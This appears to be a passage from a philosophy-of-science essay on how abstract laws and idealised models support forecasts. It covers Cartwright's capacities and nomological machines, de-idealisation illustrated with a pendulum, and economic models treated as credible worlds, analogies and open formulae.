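Cartwright concludes that no recipe leads from an abstract law to the detailed laws of particular devices. A physicist could object that there is a recipe, but that it draws on the rest of physics, which does explain why xenon glows and why ruby's frequency shifts. But this recipe would be of limited use to the person building the chamber, because she would need to know to ask about light before the chamber failed.

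### Machines that produce regularities

If capacities are so easily masked, Cartwright has to explain why the world contains any regularities. She argues in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* that a regularity needs a *nomological machine*, from the Greek word for law. This is a fixed enough arrangement of parts, with stable enough capacities, that behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment. The engineer's cylinder of carbon dioxide is a simple example. Its pressure depends regularly on its temperature because the steel is rigid and the shut valve stops gas from getting in or out.

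Cartwright's main example is a planet and the sun. The parts are two masses, M and m, at a distance r from each other. Each has the capacity to attract the other with a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant. If nothing else disturbs them, the planet follows an ellipse, as Kepler's first law requires. Cartwright calls the absence of disturbances *shielding*. Real planets also pull on one another, so their orbits are not quite perfect ellipses.

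The discovery of Neptune shows how this view differs from the usual view of laws. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as they had calculated. They kept the law of gravitation, looked for another planet and found it. Many people regard this as a triumph for a universal law. According to Cartwright, the astronomers had misdescribed the machine by wrongly assuming that it was shielded from other large bodies. On either account, they could infer an unseen planet only because they assumed that it would attract Uranus just as the known planets do. Cartwright accepts that people usually justify this assumption with the claim that all masses attract each other, but she points out that a weaker claim about the range of the capacity would be enough.

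What a system does depends on how its parts are arranged as well as on their capacities. A paper bag full of resistors and capacitors will not conduct a current. The arrangement can even reverse the usual result of a capacity. Electrons repel each other, but Towfic Shomar, a colleague of Cartwright's, designed a set-up in which this repulsion leaves two of them closer together. Both start at rest in a cylinder with one open end. The repulsion pushes one electron out of the open end, while the other stays trapped. A magnetic field then bends the path of the escaping electron into a side chamber. With suitable dimensions, this chamber is nearer to the trapped electron than the escaping one was at the start. The repulsion operates as Coulomb's law describes, but the law does not determine any motion without the rest of the apparatus.

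Cartwright therefore regards models as blueprints for nomological machines, although most are too abstract to build from. She thinks such machines are rare in nature, so predictability is the exception. Anyone who wants a predictable situation "had better engineer" it carefully. This is good advice for someone designing a laser, but it is not much help to a doctor or an economist, who has to forecast the behaviour of a system that nobody designed.

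### Rules for combining causes

In most systems, several causes act at once. To predict their joint effect, a forecaster needs to know about each cause and have a rule for combining them.

Mechanics has an excellent rule for combining forces, which is to add them as vectors. If one body pulls an object north with a force of 3 newtons and another pulls it east with a force of 4 newtons, the effect is the same as a single pull of √(3² + 4²) = 5 newtons between the two directions. If the object has a mass of 2 kilograms, it accelerates at 5/2 = 2.5 metres per second per second. According to Cartwright, even this prediction assumes that nothing stops either body from exerting its pull, that no other forces act on the object, and that everything that affects its motion is a force.

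Other subjects have different rules for combining capacities. Electrical engineers replace a complicated circuit with a simpler equivalent one before they calculate the current. Economists often treat each capacity as an equation and require all the equations to be true together. Suppose that sellers will supply 2p units of a good when its price is p pounds, and buyers will want 120 − p units. It takes both equations to determine the price. Setting supply equal to demand gives 2p = 120 − p, so the price is £40 and people buy 80 units.

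Taxes normally increase prices, but the economist Francis Edgeworth found that a tax on a good can make it cheaper, and Harold Hotelling later built a small model economy in which this happens. Suppose that two goods are partial substitutes made from the same scarce raw material, and that buyers will pay £1 less for the first good for each extra unit of either good on the market. A tax on the first good leads firms to make 2.5 fewer units of it, which frees enough material for 3 more units of the second. The fall in the first good's output raises its price by £2.50, but the extra supply of the second lowers it by £3, so the first good ends up 50p cheaper. Cartwright says that the same capacity is at work whether a tax raises the price or lowers it. An economist who knows only that taxes have a capacity to affect prices could not predict which will happen.

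A single cause can also have two opposed capacities. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 women do not take the pill, 1,000 of them become pregnant, and 5 develop a clot as a result. Another 10,000 take the pill and none becomes pregnant, but the pill gives 5 of them a clot. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the pill makes no difference, although it has caused five clots and prevented five others. In the notes on Cartwright's book, this example supports her claim that capacities are more than summaries of statistics. The example also matters for forecasts about one person, because the group average hides the fact that the pill only adds risk for a woman who could not have become pregnant anyway.

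All these cases have some way of combining the causes. Mill thought many other cases do not. He called the combination of causes mechanical when the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, and contrasted this with chemistry, where it isn't. Nobody could work out the properties of water by adding those of hydrogen to those of oxygen. Cartwright also allows that causes can change each other's capacities. An acid and a base, for example, neutralise each other when mixed, and neither can still do what it did alone.

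The *analytic method* is the practice of studying causes separately and then combining them. Cartwright (2017), in *Causal Powers*, argues that its success in many sciences gives us reason to believe in the *exercise* of a power as something distinct from both the power and the overall result. In a tug-of-war, each team has its strength before the whistle blows and exercises it afterwards, even if the rope never moves. Richard Corry has suggested that such exercises could exist without underlying powers, but Cartwright disagrees.

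For prediction, it matters more whether each cause contributes the same amount when combined with others as it does alone. The analytic method works where this is true, or where people know how the contributions change. The method's success with forces is therefore weak evidence that it will work for a mixture of drugs. A pharmacist who has tested two drugs separately still needs to know whether they interact.

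### Whether capacities are empty

Critics of capacities suspect that Cartwright's explanations are no better than that of the medical student in a Molière play, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Unless Cartwright can specify when an inversion will exercise its capacity, her claim seems as trivial as a ceteris paribus law that no exception could refute.

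Cartwright replies by contrasting charge with her own irritability. Her family know she is irritable only from having seen her get irritated. Physicists, however, can establish that a body is charged without watching it attract or repel the body they are interested in. Coulomb's law also gives the exact strength of the attraction or repulsion, and mechanics has a rule for combining this force with others. Someone who ascribes this capacity to a body can therefore turn out to be wrong.

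This reply works well for charge, but less well for many other capacities people use in forecasting. Aspirin is easy to identify, but the strength of its effect varies between patients, and no general rule combines it with everything else that affects a headache. Knowing that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches still gives a patient reason to try it. Cartwright gave The Philosophers' Magazine a similar example about a pin stuck between floorboards. She has no exact law for the pin, but she knows that magnets attract pins, so she might fetch a magnet. As she puts it elsewhere, knowledge of capacities "suggests strategies rather than underwriting conclusions". Such knowledge is enough if she can try the magnet, but she would need more to predict whether it will work.

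A different critic might accept that capacity claims have content but say that all of it comes from observed behaviour, so scientists could reason directly from the observations and leave capacities out. Cartwright answers that nobody has observations free of capacities. Even redness, she says, is partly a capacity to look a certain way in certain conditions. This reply doesn't seem decisive, because the critic could count only instrument readings as observations. Her argument about the word "attract" is stronger. One body attracted by the Earth moves towards it, another sits still on a shelf, and a third moves away in a rocket. Their behaviour has nothing in common that would justify the word, yet physicists need to describe what the Earth is doing to all three.

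### The banknote in the square

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath gave the example of a thousand-mark banknote that falls in a public square and flutters in the wind. Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, describes how Cartwright uses it against *fundamentalism*, her name for the view that true laws of nature govern all matter at all times and places. A small, heavy ball dropped in a vacuum obeys Newton's second law, F = ma, with gravity as the force. The banknote lands far from where a calculation using only gravity and this law would put it.

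A fundamentalist will say that the wind also exerts a force on the note. Suppose the note weighs one gram and has an area of 100 square centimetres. A breeze of 3 metres a second hitting it face-on would push it with a force of roughly 0.05 newtons, more than five times its weight. If the note turns edge-on, the push almost disappears. This estimate uses a standard formula for the drag on a flat plate, which includes a number that engineers obtain by experiment. The formula assumes that the plate is stiff and the wind is steady, but the banknote bends and spins, and the wind in a square comes in gusts.

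Cartwright accepts that someone could record how the note moved and calculate what forces would have produced that motion. But someone could do this for any motion, so it can't be evidence that F = ma holds. According to Hoefer, she thinks the fundamentalist must take on faith both that those forces really acted on the note and that physics could in principle derive them. She would rather say that the second law doesn't cover the note's fall unless someone can produce a good model of it.

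One can defend universal laws by denying that they are meant to describe movements. In 1981 Lewis Creary distinguished laws of influence, which describe the forces that act in given conditions, from laws of action, which describe what happens when those forces act together. On his view, the law of gravitation can be true of the banknote in a gale, because the Earth pulls on it with the same force whatever the wind does. Cartwright replied that there are few general laws of action like the one for adding forces. That is a good reason to doubt that Creary's laws will yield many forecasts, but it does not show that the laws of influence are false.

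The dispute is also about whether component forces exist. In her early work, Cartwright held that only the total force on a body is real, and that the component forces are a device for calculating it. Rowbottom argues on historical and operational grounds that component forces do exist. Massin, in *The Composition of Forces*, thinks that both total and component forces exist, and identifies the total with those component forces that do not prevent one another from accelerating the body. All three views lead to the same prediction of how a charged body will move.

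Hoefer's more ambitious argument starts from the hydrogen atom. Physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation exactly for one electron and one proton, which gives the atom's possible energies as −13.6 electronvolts divided by 1, 4, 9 and so on. When an electron drops from the third level to the second, it should release 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) ≈ 1.89 electronvolts as light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. Hydrogen does glow red at that wavelength. If physicists knew only that opposite charges have a capacity to attract each other, they would expect the electron to crash into the proton. They could add that the two particles have a capacity to form atoms, but this claim would be trivial without the equation. Hoefer concludes that the law, rather than the capacities, explains the atom's behaviour.

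This seems to me the hardest case for Cartwright, but she has an answer.

The attraction between the charges is a term in the equation, so the calculation uses the capacity as well as the law. The equation also describes an atom with nothing near it. As Hüttemann notes, a hydrogen atom in a magnetic field needs a different version of the equation. A fundamentalist can fairly reply that physicists know which version to use, and that we would expect this if a single law governed both atoms.

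Hoefer's other example is gravity, which nothing can block. Everything on Earth falls when unsupported, and at the same rate apart from the effects of air resistance. A banknote falls as fast as a stone in a vacuum. This supports the claim that gravity also acts on the banknote in the square, but it is weaker evidence that physical laws determine every detail of the note's path. Cartwright told The Philosophers' Magazine that the disagreement is about how large an induction to make. She will generalise from the successful models to similar situations, but regards anything wider as a leap of faith.

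Lipton points out that a complete set of laws could still exist, unknown to anyone forever, even though physicists have failed to model many real situations. But he says that their record of failure suggests there is no such set. In *Reply*, Cartwright accepts his assessment of the arguments, admits that she sometimes overstates her own, and writes that "the case is still out".

A forecaster doesn't have to settle this dispute first. Hoefer thinks that the complexity of larger atoms hides the exact operation of the law from physicists, and the wind in the square would hide it much more. Even if he is right that universal laws fix where the banknote lands, anyone who wants to predict the spot has to add the gusts, the buildings and the stiffness of the paper to the model, and each addition has to make the forecast more accurate.

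## The view that idealisations can be corrected step by step

Galileo knew that his law of the pendulum was not exactly true of the pendulums he built. His ideal pendulum meets no air resistance, so it swings for ever, and the time each swing takes depends only on the length of the string. The swings of his real pendulums got smaller and did not all take the same time. Wayne points out in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* that physicists have nevertheless used the law ever since to explain how real pendulums behave.

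In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), the philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that scientists can often work out how much error a false assumption introduces into their result and correct for it. Philosophers call this step-by-step correction *de-idealisation*.

One of McMullin's examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen, in which an electron orbits a proton. If the proton is infinitely heavy, and so never moves, the model gives a wavelength of 656.11 nanometres for hydrogen's red light. But a real proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so it moves slightly. A formula already existed in mechanics for two bodies that circle each other, and using it lengthens the predicted wavelength by one part in 1,836, to 656.47 nanometres. The measured value in a vacuum is about 656.46. Arnold Sommerfeld later allowed for relativity, which matters because the electron moves fast, and accounted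 for the way hydrogen's light splits into closely spaced lines.

McMullin thought that a model that keeps leading to successful corrections must be roughly right about how its target is built. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, calls this argument "a cheap way out". Bohr's model is itself a reason for caution, because according to quantum mechanics, which replaced it, electrons do not follow orbits. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, note that physicists abandoned the model partly because some of its disagreements with experiment remained after every refinement. Repeated successful corrections for hydrogen were therefore weak evidence that the model would work for other atoms, such as helium.

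### Nowak's sequence of laws

In the 1970s the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak described this kind of correction more formally. Suppose a scientist wants to predict a quantity F. She thinks it depends mainly on some essential factors H, and to a lesser extent on two secondary factors, p₁ and p₂. Nowak's scheme gives her a sequence of three laws:

If p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 0, then F = f₂(H).

If p₁ = 0 and p₂ ≠ 0, then F = f₁(H, p₂).

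If p₁ ≠ 0 and p₂ ≠ 0, then F = f₀(H, p₁, p₂).

The subscript on each f is the number of idealising assumptions still in force. Nowak called each step down the list a *concretisation*. The formulas have to be consistent, so f₁ must give the same answer as f₂ when p₂ is zero.

The three laws cannot contradict one another, because they apply under different conditions. The top two may not be about anything real, as the Humean dilemma would suggest, but the last one is about real systems. Unlike Friend's meta-laws, it also gives a forecaster the size of each secondary factor's effect, which f₀ specifies.

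Scientists rarely make every correction on such a list. According to Nowak, quoted in *Deidealization*, they normally make a few and then treat everything else as a deviation of at most some threshold ε. A scientist who stops after one correction claims that, in the real system, F differs from f₁(H, p₂) by at most ε.

### A one-metre pendulum

For a pendulum, F is the period, which is the time of one full swing there and back. The essential factors are the length L and the acceleration due to gravity g, about 9.81 metres per second per second. If the rod weighs nothing and there is no air, the angle θ between the pendulum and the vertical obeys

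d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ.

A pendulum's equation of motion is much easier to solve if θ replaces sin θ, as in Frigg's example of the playground swing. The period is then T₀ = 2π√(L/g), which is 2.006 seconds for a one-metre pendulum, however widely it swings.

But at 45 degrees, according to the textbook chapter *Pendulums*, θ is 11 per cent larger than sin θ. Adding the next term in the series for the sine reduces the error to 0.35 per cent, and one more term reduces it to 0.005 per cent. For a pendulum that swings out to an angle A on each side, measured in radians, extra terms of this kind give

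T ≈ T₀(1 + A²/16 + 11A⁴/3072).

If A is 20 degrees, or 0.349 radians, the A² term adds 0.0153 seconds and the A⁴ term adds 0.0001. The period is therefore about 2.021 seconds.

The rod's mass matters too. A uniform rod of mass m, with a small bob of mass M at the end, multiplies the period by

√[(1 + m/3M) / (1 + m/2M)].

This is always less than one, because most of the rod is closer to the pivot than the bob is, and shorter pendulums swing faster. For a rod a tenth as heavy as the bob, it is 0.992.

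| What the calculation allows for | Period (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Neither correction | 2.006 |
| The 20° swing only | 2.021 |
| The rod's mass only | 1.990 |
| Both | 2.005 |

Air resistance is more complicated. If it is proportional to speed, the equation for small swings becomes

d²θ/dt² + 2α dθ/dt + (g/L)θ = 0,

where α is a number that someone can find by timing how quickly the swings die away. Suppose they shrink by half in five minutes. Then α is about 0.0023 per second, and the new term lengthens the period by less than a millionth of a second. But the air has also reduced the swing from 20 degrees to 10, and for a pendulum with a very light rod this shortens the period from 2.021 seconds to 2.010. An experimenter who considered only the direct effect would ignore the air, and within five minutes her forecast would be wrong by a hundredth of a second.

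When to stop adding corrections depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who times a single swing with a stopwatch may be out by a fifth of a second, so none of these corrections would help him. A clockmaker whose pendulum keeps swinging to 20 degrees needs the A² term, because without it her clock would lose about eleven minutes a day. She also needs the A⁴ term, which accounts for nearly five seconds a day, but she can probably leave out the next term, which accounts for less than a tenth of a second a day.

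She can prove mathematically that the rest of this series is small, but she can't use mathematics to list every physical influence on her clock. The rod may bend, for example, or the support may move. Measurement can help. *Pendulum*, a 1986 article in the *American Journal of Physics*, discusses the corrections needed to measure g with a pendulum and describes a simple experiment that determined it to four significant figures. Someone who timed a 20-degree swing and used the uncorrected formula would get 9.66 m/s² instead of 9.81. If her corrected figure agrees with one obtained in another way, such as by timing falling weights, whatever she has left out probably makes little difference to that pendulum.

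Wayne thinks that even Galileo's pendulum cannot be corrected in McMullin's sense. The air resistance on a real bob includes a part that grows with the square of the bob's speed. The usual method of adding small corrections fails for the resulting equation, because some of the corrections grow without limit over many swings. Physicists instead use methods that assume from the start that the size of the swing changes slowly. Wayne objects that this assumption comes from watching pendulums and not from the theory. He adds that even slight resistance of this kind eventually makes a pendulum behave quite differently from an ideal one.

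The second objection is too strong, because it applies equally to resistance proportional to speed, which Wayne agrees can be corrected for in a principled way. The first is less serious than it looks, because anyone who doubts that the swing changes slowly can check by solving the equation numerically. But the example gives forecasters a reason to state how far ahead a correction is meant to work, since one that works very well for ten swings may be useless for ten thousand.

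### Whether each correction should improve the forecast

The philosopher Ronald Laymon used de-idealisation to explain how experiments can test a theory when the assumptions used to apply it are known to be false. Roughly, he proposed that a theory is confirmed if truer assumptions lead to better predictions, and disconfirmed if no improvement in the assumptions would make its predictions better. This proposal is attractive because it does not require any single prediction to be exactly right.

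But correcting only one idealisation can make a prediction worse. In the table, the uncorrected calculation for the pendulum with the heavier rod is wrong by less than a thousandth of a second, because its two errors almost cancel. Correcting only for the swing makes it much less accurate, although the new assumption is truer and the mechanics is correct. Similarly, correcting the gas equation only for the size of the molecules raises the predicted pressure in the engineer's cylinder from 24.9 bar to 26.1, further from her supposed reading of 22.4.

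Laymon's criterion is therefore more plausible for a whole series of corrections than for each step. This makes it harder to apply, because a scientist whose latest correction has made the predictions worse may not know whether another correction will fix them.

Newton's theory of gravity once faced this uncertainty. The Moon's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and early calculations gave only about half the observed rate. Luo and Chua quote the astronomer John Herschel, who wrote that the discrepancy shook people's faith in the theory. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut then accounted for the rest of the motion by keeping terms that earlier calculations had dropped. This was a success for step-by-step correction, but it didn't require a truer description of the Sun, the Earth or the Moon. Keeping more terms is usually easier than finding a cause that nobody has thought of.

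### Corrections with no place in the formula

Cartwright's reply to McMullin concerns causes of this kind. An abstract law such as "inversions amplify" has no term for the material, so it contains no quantity that anyone could measure to find out how far the law is from the truth. Nowak's scheme would not help, because it starts from a list of secondary factors, and Glaser's list would not at first have included the light that xenon emits.

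McMullin had partly allowed for this. Bakshi explains that McMullin distinguished *formal* idealisation, where scientists improve a model by making its simplified features more exact, from *material* idealisation, where they leave part of the model unspecified for the time being. Bohr's model, for instance, left open what was inside the proton. McMullin regarded such gaps as starting points for research. They often are, but a forecaster may have to make a prediction before that research is done. *Deidealization* reports a related complaint by the philosopher Robert Batterman, who finds it paradoxical to justify an idealisation by saying that someone will eventually be able to remove it.

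### Infinitely many molecules

Batterman also argues that some idealisations can't be removed even when physicists know exactly which assumption is false. His best-known example is phase transitions, such as the boiling of water. Physicists usually define a phase transition as a sudden break, such as a kink, in the function they use to calculate a substance's properties. In standard models this function is smooth for any finite number of molecules, and a break appears only when the number is infinite. By this definition, a litre of water never boils, because it has a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10²⁵.

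Putting the true number of molecules back into the calculation therefore seems to remove the result instead of correcting it. Luo and Chua cite John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealisations are removed. Taken strictly, the principle would make boiling an illusion, so either the principle or the definition must be flawed.

Jeremy Butterfield, a British philosopher of physics, argued in 2011 that the behaviour people observe already appears in large finite systems. For example, the curve y = tanh(Nx) rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If N is 10, nearly all of the rise happens between x = −0.3 and x = 0.3. If N is 10²⁵, it happens between −3 × 10⁻²⁵ and 3 × 10⁻²⁵, and no instrument could distinguish it from a jump. As N grows, the height of the curve at any given point gets closer and closer to its value in the infinite limit. Infinity looks indispensable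 to someone who asks only whether the curve jumps, because it doesn't jump for any finite N.

John Norton's 2012 answer depends on a distinction that Bakshi sets out. Norton calls an inexact description of the target an *approximation*. He uses *idealisation* only for a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. For a stone falling from rest through thin air, the statement that its speed after a time t is roughly gt is an approximation, while an imaginary stone falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, is an idealisation.

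When a quantity is taken to infinity, there may be no idealised system to imagine alongside the real one. A sphere of radius r has a surface-area-to-volume ratio of 3/r. This ratio approaches zero as the sphere grows, so zero is a good approximation for an enormous sphere, but there is no infinitely large sphere whose ratio is exactly zero. Norton argues that physicists can use the limiting values for boiling in the same way, without supposing that an infinite quantity of water exists.

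Luo and Chua think answers like these have largely dealt with Batterman's worry. That seems right for forecasting whenever someone can show that the real system is large enough. The water in a kettle clearly is, but a cluster of a few hundred atoms can melt gradually over a range of temperatures, and there the infinite model would be misleading. Batterman, however, is mainly interested in explanation. He holds that idealisations can help show which details are irrelevant, and that putting those details back would defeat the purpose. A forecaster can accept this and still treat the limit as an approximation.

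Some limits are discontinuous, and Luo and Chua give an example from cosmology. Einstein's equations contain a number called the cosmological constant. If physicists let it shrink to zero to get from a curved universe to a flat one, the energy jumps rather than changing smoothly. So they can't assume that a very small constant makes only a small difference to the energy.

### Models that do not come apart

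In *Deidealization*, Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan take their examples from economics, where corrections are usually harder. They argue that de-idealising a model rarely means undoing the simplifications that produced it. Many modellers started with something simple rather than with a detailed description of the economy, so they have no fuller version to go back to.

Adding omitted causes is difficult because they may affect one another and the causes already in the model. Causes that are negligible separately may also matter together. If an economist ignores twenty influences that each raise a price by half a per cent, her forecast will be about 10 per cent too low.

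Other assumptions are there to make the mathematics work, and it can be hard to say what a truer version would be. Knuuttila and Morgan borrow an example from the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who notes that some models assume people draw the value they place on a good from a continuous probability distribution. An economist could use a discrete distribution instead, but that would hardly be more realistic if people don't form their valuations by drawing from a distribution.

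Correcting a model may also mean rethinking its concepts. The economist Frank Knight imagined a person with perfect knowledge of the present and the future, whom he later described as a slot machine, with no intelligence or power of reasoning. Someone who wanted to correct the model would have to add intelligence and reasoning as well as limit the person's knowledge. Knight did not leave out intelligence by setting a term in a formula to zero, so it cannot be added by changing that term's value.

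Finally, a correction that works in one place may not work in another. Field experiments on reducing poverty often start from an idealised model of how people behave. Knuuttila and Morgan observe that researchers may adapt such a model successfully to one site and then find that it works less well elsewhere. The researchers then have to remove some of the local detail and adapt the model again.

These examples are good evidence against the view that a single series of corrections leads from an ideal model to the real system, which is an easy way to read Nowak's scheme. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, similarly argues that philosophers are usually wrong to assume that a model's accurate parts can be separated from its inaccurate ones. But economists can sometimes make a model more realistic, and Cevolani and Peruzzi (2021), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*,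 use a case study to defend doing so.

Luo and Chua accept much of the criticism but think it targets an unreasonable demand. Nobody has a complete description of any real system, so nobody can justify a model by working back to one. They think it is enough to show that a model is close, in the respects that matter, to something more realistic. The van der Waals equation can serve as the more realistic comparison for the ideal gas law, even though it is also false.

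They also describe ways to check a model without correcting its assumptions one by one. The first models of black holes were perfectly symmetrical, and many physicists long suspected that the *singularities* inside them, where the theory breaks down, were a product of the symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. This was good evidence that the symmetry was not responsible, though their proofs do not determine the details of any particular black hole.

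Researchers can also compare successive versions of a model with measurements. The Ising model represents a magnet or a fluid as a grid of points, each in one of two states. In the 1960s physicists used it to calculate a number, δ, that describes how a fluid's pressure varies with its volume near a critical point. Older models gave 3, the Ising model gave about 5.2, and experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising model's error of 1.0 was only slightly smaller than the older models' error of 1.2, though Luo and Chua count the result in its favour. The later history they describe is more persuasive, because the agreement improved as physicists refined both the model and the experiments. Such a record also indicates how large the model's errors usually are, which is useful to a forecaster whose system resembles those already measured.

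### When the method works

Step-by-step correction works best when the forecaster can measure, on the system itself, whatever the model gets wrong. The clockmaker can measure how far her pendulum swings, weigh its rod and time how quickly its swings die away. She can also use theory to calculate how each of these affects the period and how one correction alters another. Air resistance, for example, reduces the swing, and so changes the correction for the swing's size.

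Small departures from the ideal must also have small effects throughout the period the forecast covers. This is true of the rod's mass but not of the cosmological constant in Luo and Chua's example. The corrections she leaves out must together be too small to affect how she uses the forecast. She can't prove this for causes she has never thought of, so she needs to have tested the corrected model on this clock or on others built like it.

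An economist forecasting how a higher minimum wage will affect jobs in one town rarely has everything she needs to correct her model step by step. She may have a good model of how wages affect hiring, and know that it ignores commuting, local monopolies and employers' habits. But she probably has no formula for how much each of these would change the result, and she may not know which of them matter in that town until she has studied it.

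## The view that models are templates for a local hypothesis

The economist in that town could use her model as a source of hypotheses instead of correcting it until it forecasts local employment. For example, she could take from it the hypothesis that employers who face little competition for workers will not cut jobs when the minimum wage rises, and test whether this is true of the employers she is studying. Several philosophers and economists think that people should use most simple economic models in roughly this way, and that it is a mistake to expect the model itself to predict what a particular system will do. They disagree about how someone gets from the model to a conclusion about the real world, and about how much the model supports that conclusion.

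### Imaginary markets and cities

Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, asks what economists learned from Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to £2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Only the owner knows how good a car is. If the price is £1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth £500 on average to their owners and £750 to buyers, so nobody will pay £1,000. At any other price, buyers can expect a car worth at most three-quarters of what they pay, so no cars are sold. If owners knew as little as buyers, each car would have an expected value of £1,000 to its owner and £1,500 to a buyer, and they could trade at any price in between.

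People do buy used cars, so Akerlof was not forecasting that the market would collapse. Sugden thinks he wanted readers to accept the broader claim that real markets have less trade when sellers know more than buyers. But Akerlof proved this only for a market with two types of trader, no aversion to risk and the values he chose.

Sugden's other example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling asks his readers to scatter dimes and pennies over an eight-by-eight board, leaving some squares empty. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of the coins next to it are of the same kind. Otherwise the reader moves it to the nearest empty square where this is true. The dimes and pennies usually end up in sharply separate areas, even though the rule allows a lot of mixing. Sugden tried this on a computer and got the same result. Schelling's point was that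 a city may be sharply segregated even if few of its residents want it to be.

Sugden argues that we can reason from these imaginary places to real ones only by induction. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar forces probably operate there. In his view, Schelling's board can count as one more city on this list if it is *credible*, meaning that a city like it could exist, given what we know about how people behave. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose invented characters act as real people might.

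This is a plausible account of why readers find Schelling's explanation convincing, but it is little help in making a forecast about Cleveland. If most families there can't afford to move, their preferences about neighbours may have hardly any effect. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, object that people can judge a model's credibility only by what they already know, so they can learn little more from finding it credible. They accept that credibility can help someone decide which hypotheses to consider.

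### Isolated mechanisms and robust results

The Finnish philosopher Uskali Mäki thinks that a model can be true of something real even though many of its assumptions are false. In his view, a modeller isolates one mechanism in thought by keeping everything else out, as an experimenter does with screens and vacuum pumps. One of his examples is Johann Heinrich von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of a single town on a uniform plain. Because bringing goods from further away costs more, different kinds of farming form rings around the town. No real region is perfectly uniform, but assuming there are no hills or rivers isolates the effect of distance.

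Sugden doubts that this view fits his own examples. He asks what would have to be removed from a real city, such as Norwich, to turn it into Schelling's checkerboard. Schelling invented the grid because it was easy to work with. This is a good objection to treating every model as an isolation, although von Thünen's plain does seem to be one. A forecaster who accepts Mäki's view still has the difficulty that arose for capacities, because she has to know what the isolated mechanism does when other things are present.

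She also has to know that the result comes from the mechanism and not from some convenient assumption. She can check this by *robustness analysis*, which means deriving the same result from several different sets of assumptions. Sugden, for instance, is fairly confident that Schelling's coins would also separate on a board made of triangles or hexagons.

In 2010 the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended robustness analysis as a way to guard against error. They distinguished a model's assumptions about the main causes, for which there may be independent evidence, from assumptions that only make the mathematics manageable. If the result still follows when the mathematical assumptions are changed, there is more reason to think the main causes are responsible for it. They did not think this could replace evidence about whether those causes exist in the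 world.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in 2011 that some idealisations remain in every version of a model, and that the versions are rarely independent of one another. This dependence can make it much more likely that all the versions are wrong. Suppose each of five models has a one-in-five chance of giving the wrong result. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the errors all come from a single assumption the models share, the chance is still 1 in 5.

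Robustness analysis is therefore useful only against errors in the assumptions the modeller has varied. An economist who derives the same result for cautious and reckless bidders has learned that the result doesn't depend on their attitude to risk. But if all her bidders are perfectly rational, she still doesn't know what happens when they make mistakes. Sugden also points out that all of this reasoning stays within the world of models.

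### Reasoning by analogy

Hoyningen-Huene (2018), in *Sugden on Economic Models*, agrees with Sugden that a model must be significantly similar to the world in some way for people to learn about the world from it, but questions whether the inference is inductive. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013), in *Economic Models as Analogies*, base their account on similarity. They distinguish reasoning from rules, which apply to everything of a certain kind, from reasoning directly from one case to another. A doctor reasons from cases if she expects a patient to recover slowly because two similar patients did. They propose that economists often use a model as an imaginary case of this sort.

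Their example is the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. If both players care only about money and know this about each other, the proposer will offer almost nothing and the other will accept. People behave differently in experiments. These experiments would have refuted the theoretical result if it were a rule about how people play, but economists can keep both the result and the experiments if they treat the result as a case. Someone predicting how two companies will split £10 million must then decide whether the companies are more like the players in the theory or the students in the experiments.

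This explains why economists keep models whose assumptions psychologists have refuted. It also means that the forecast depends on a judgement about similarity that can't be derived from the model. Gilboa and his colleagues leave that judgement to the model's users, and accept that the model's author may disagree with them. If two economists make opposite forecasts about the companies because they see different similarities, they need evidence about how such companies negotiate.

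Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues propose a stricter test for prediction in *Economics* (2018). They count a theory as predicting an outcome only if the outcome follows on every plausible way of modelling the situation. By this standard, game theory makes no unique prediction about the ultimatum game, because players who care about fairness are as plausible as players who care only about money. Economists can still use a theory that fails this test to criticise an argument. Suppose a government plans a tax of £1 on a good that sells a million units a year, and expects to collect £1 million. An economist can point out that people may buy less of the good when it costs more, even if she does not know how much less.

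### Open formulae

Alexandrova thinks that a model often supplies an unfinished sentence. Alexandrova (2008), in *What Experimental Economics Teaches Us About Models*, calls this an *open formula*, and it has roughly the following form:

In some situation x, which may or may not meet the conditions C₁ … Cₙ, the feature F causes the behaviour B.

F, B and the conditions come from the model, but x is a blank. Like "x is taller than Everest", the formula is neither true nor false until someone fills in the blank.

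One of her examples is a sealed-bid auction with two bidders. In a *first-price* auction, the higher bidder wins and pays what she bid. Suppose that each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, that neither knows the other's, and that neither minds risk. Then each should bid half her valuation if she expects the other to do the same. A bidder who values the item at £80 and bids £40 has an 80 per cent chance of gaining £40, so her average gain is £32. If she bids £30, she has a 60 per cent chance of gaining £50, an average of £30. If she bids £50, she is certain to win but gains only £30. In a *second-price* auction, the winner pays the other bidder's bid, so she has no reason to bid less than £80.

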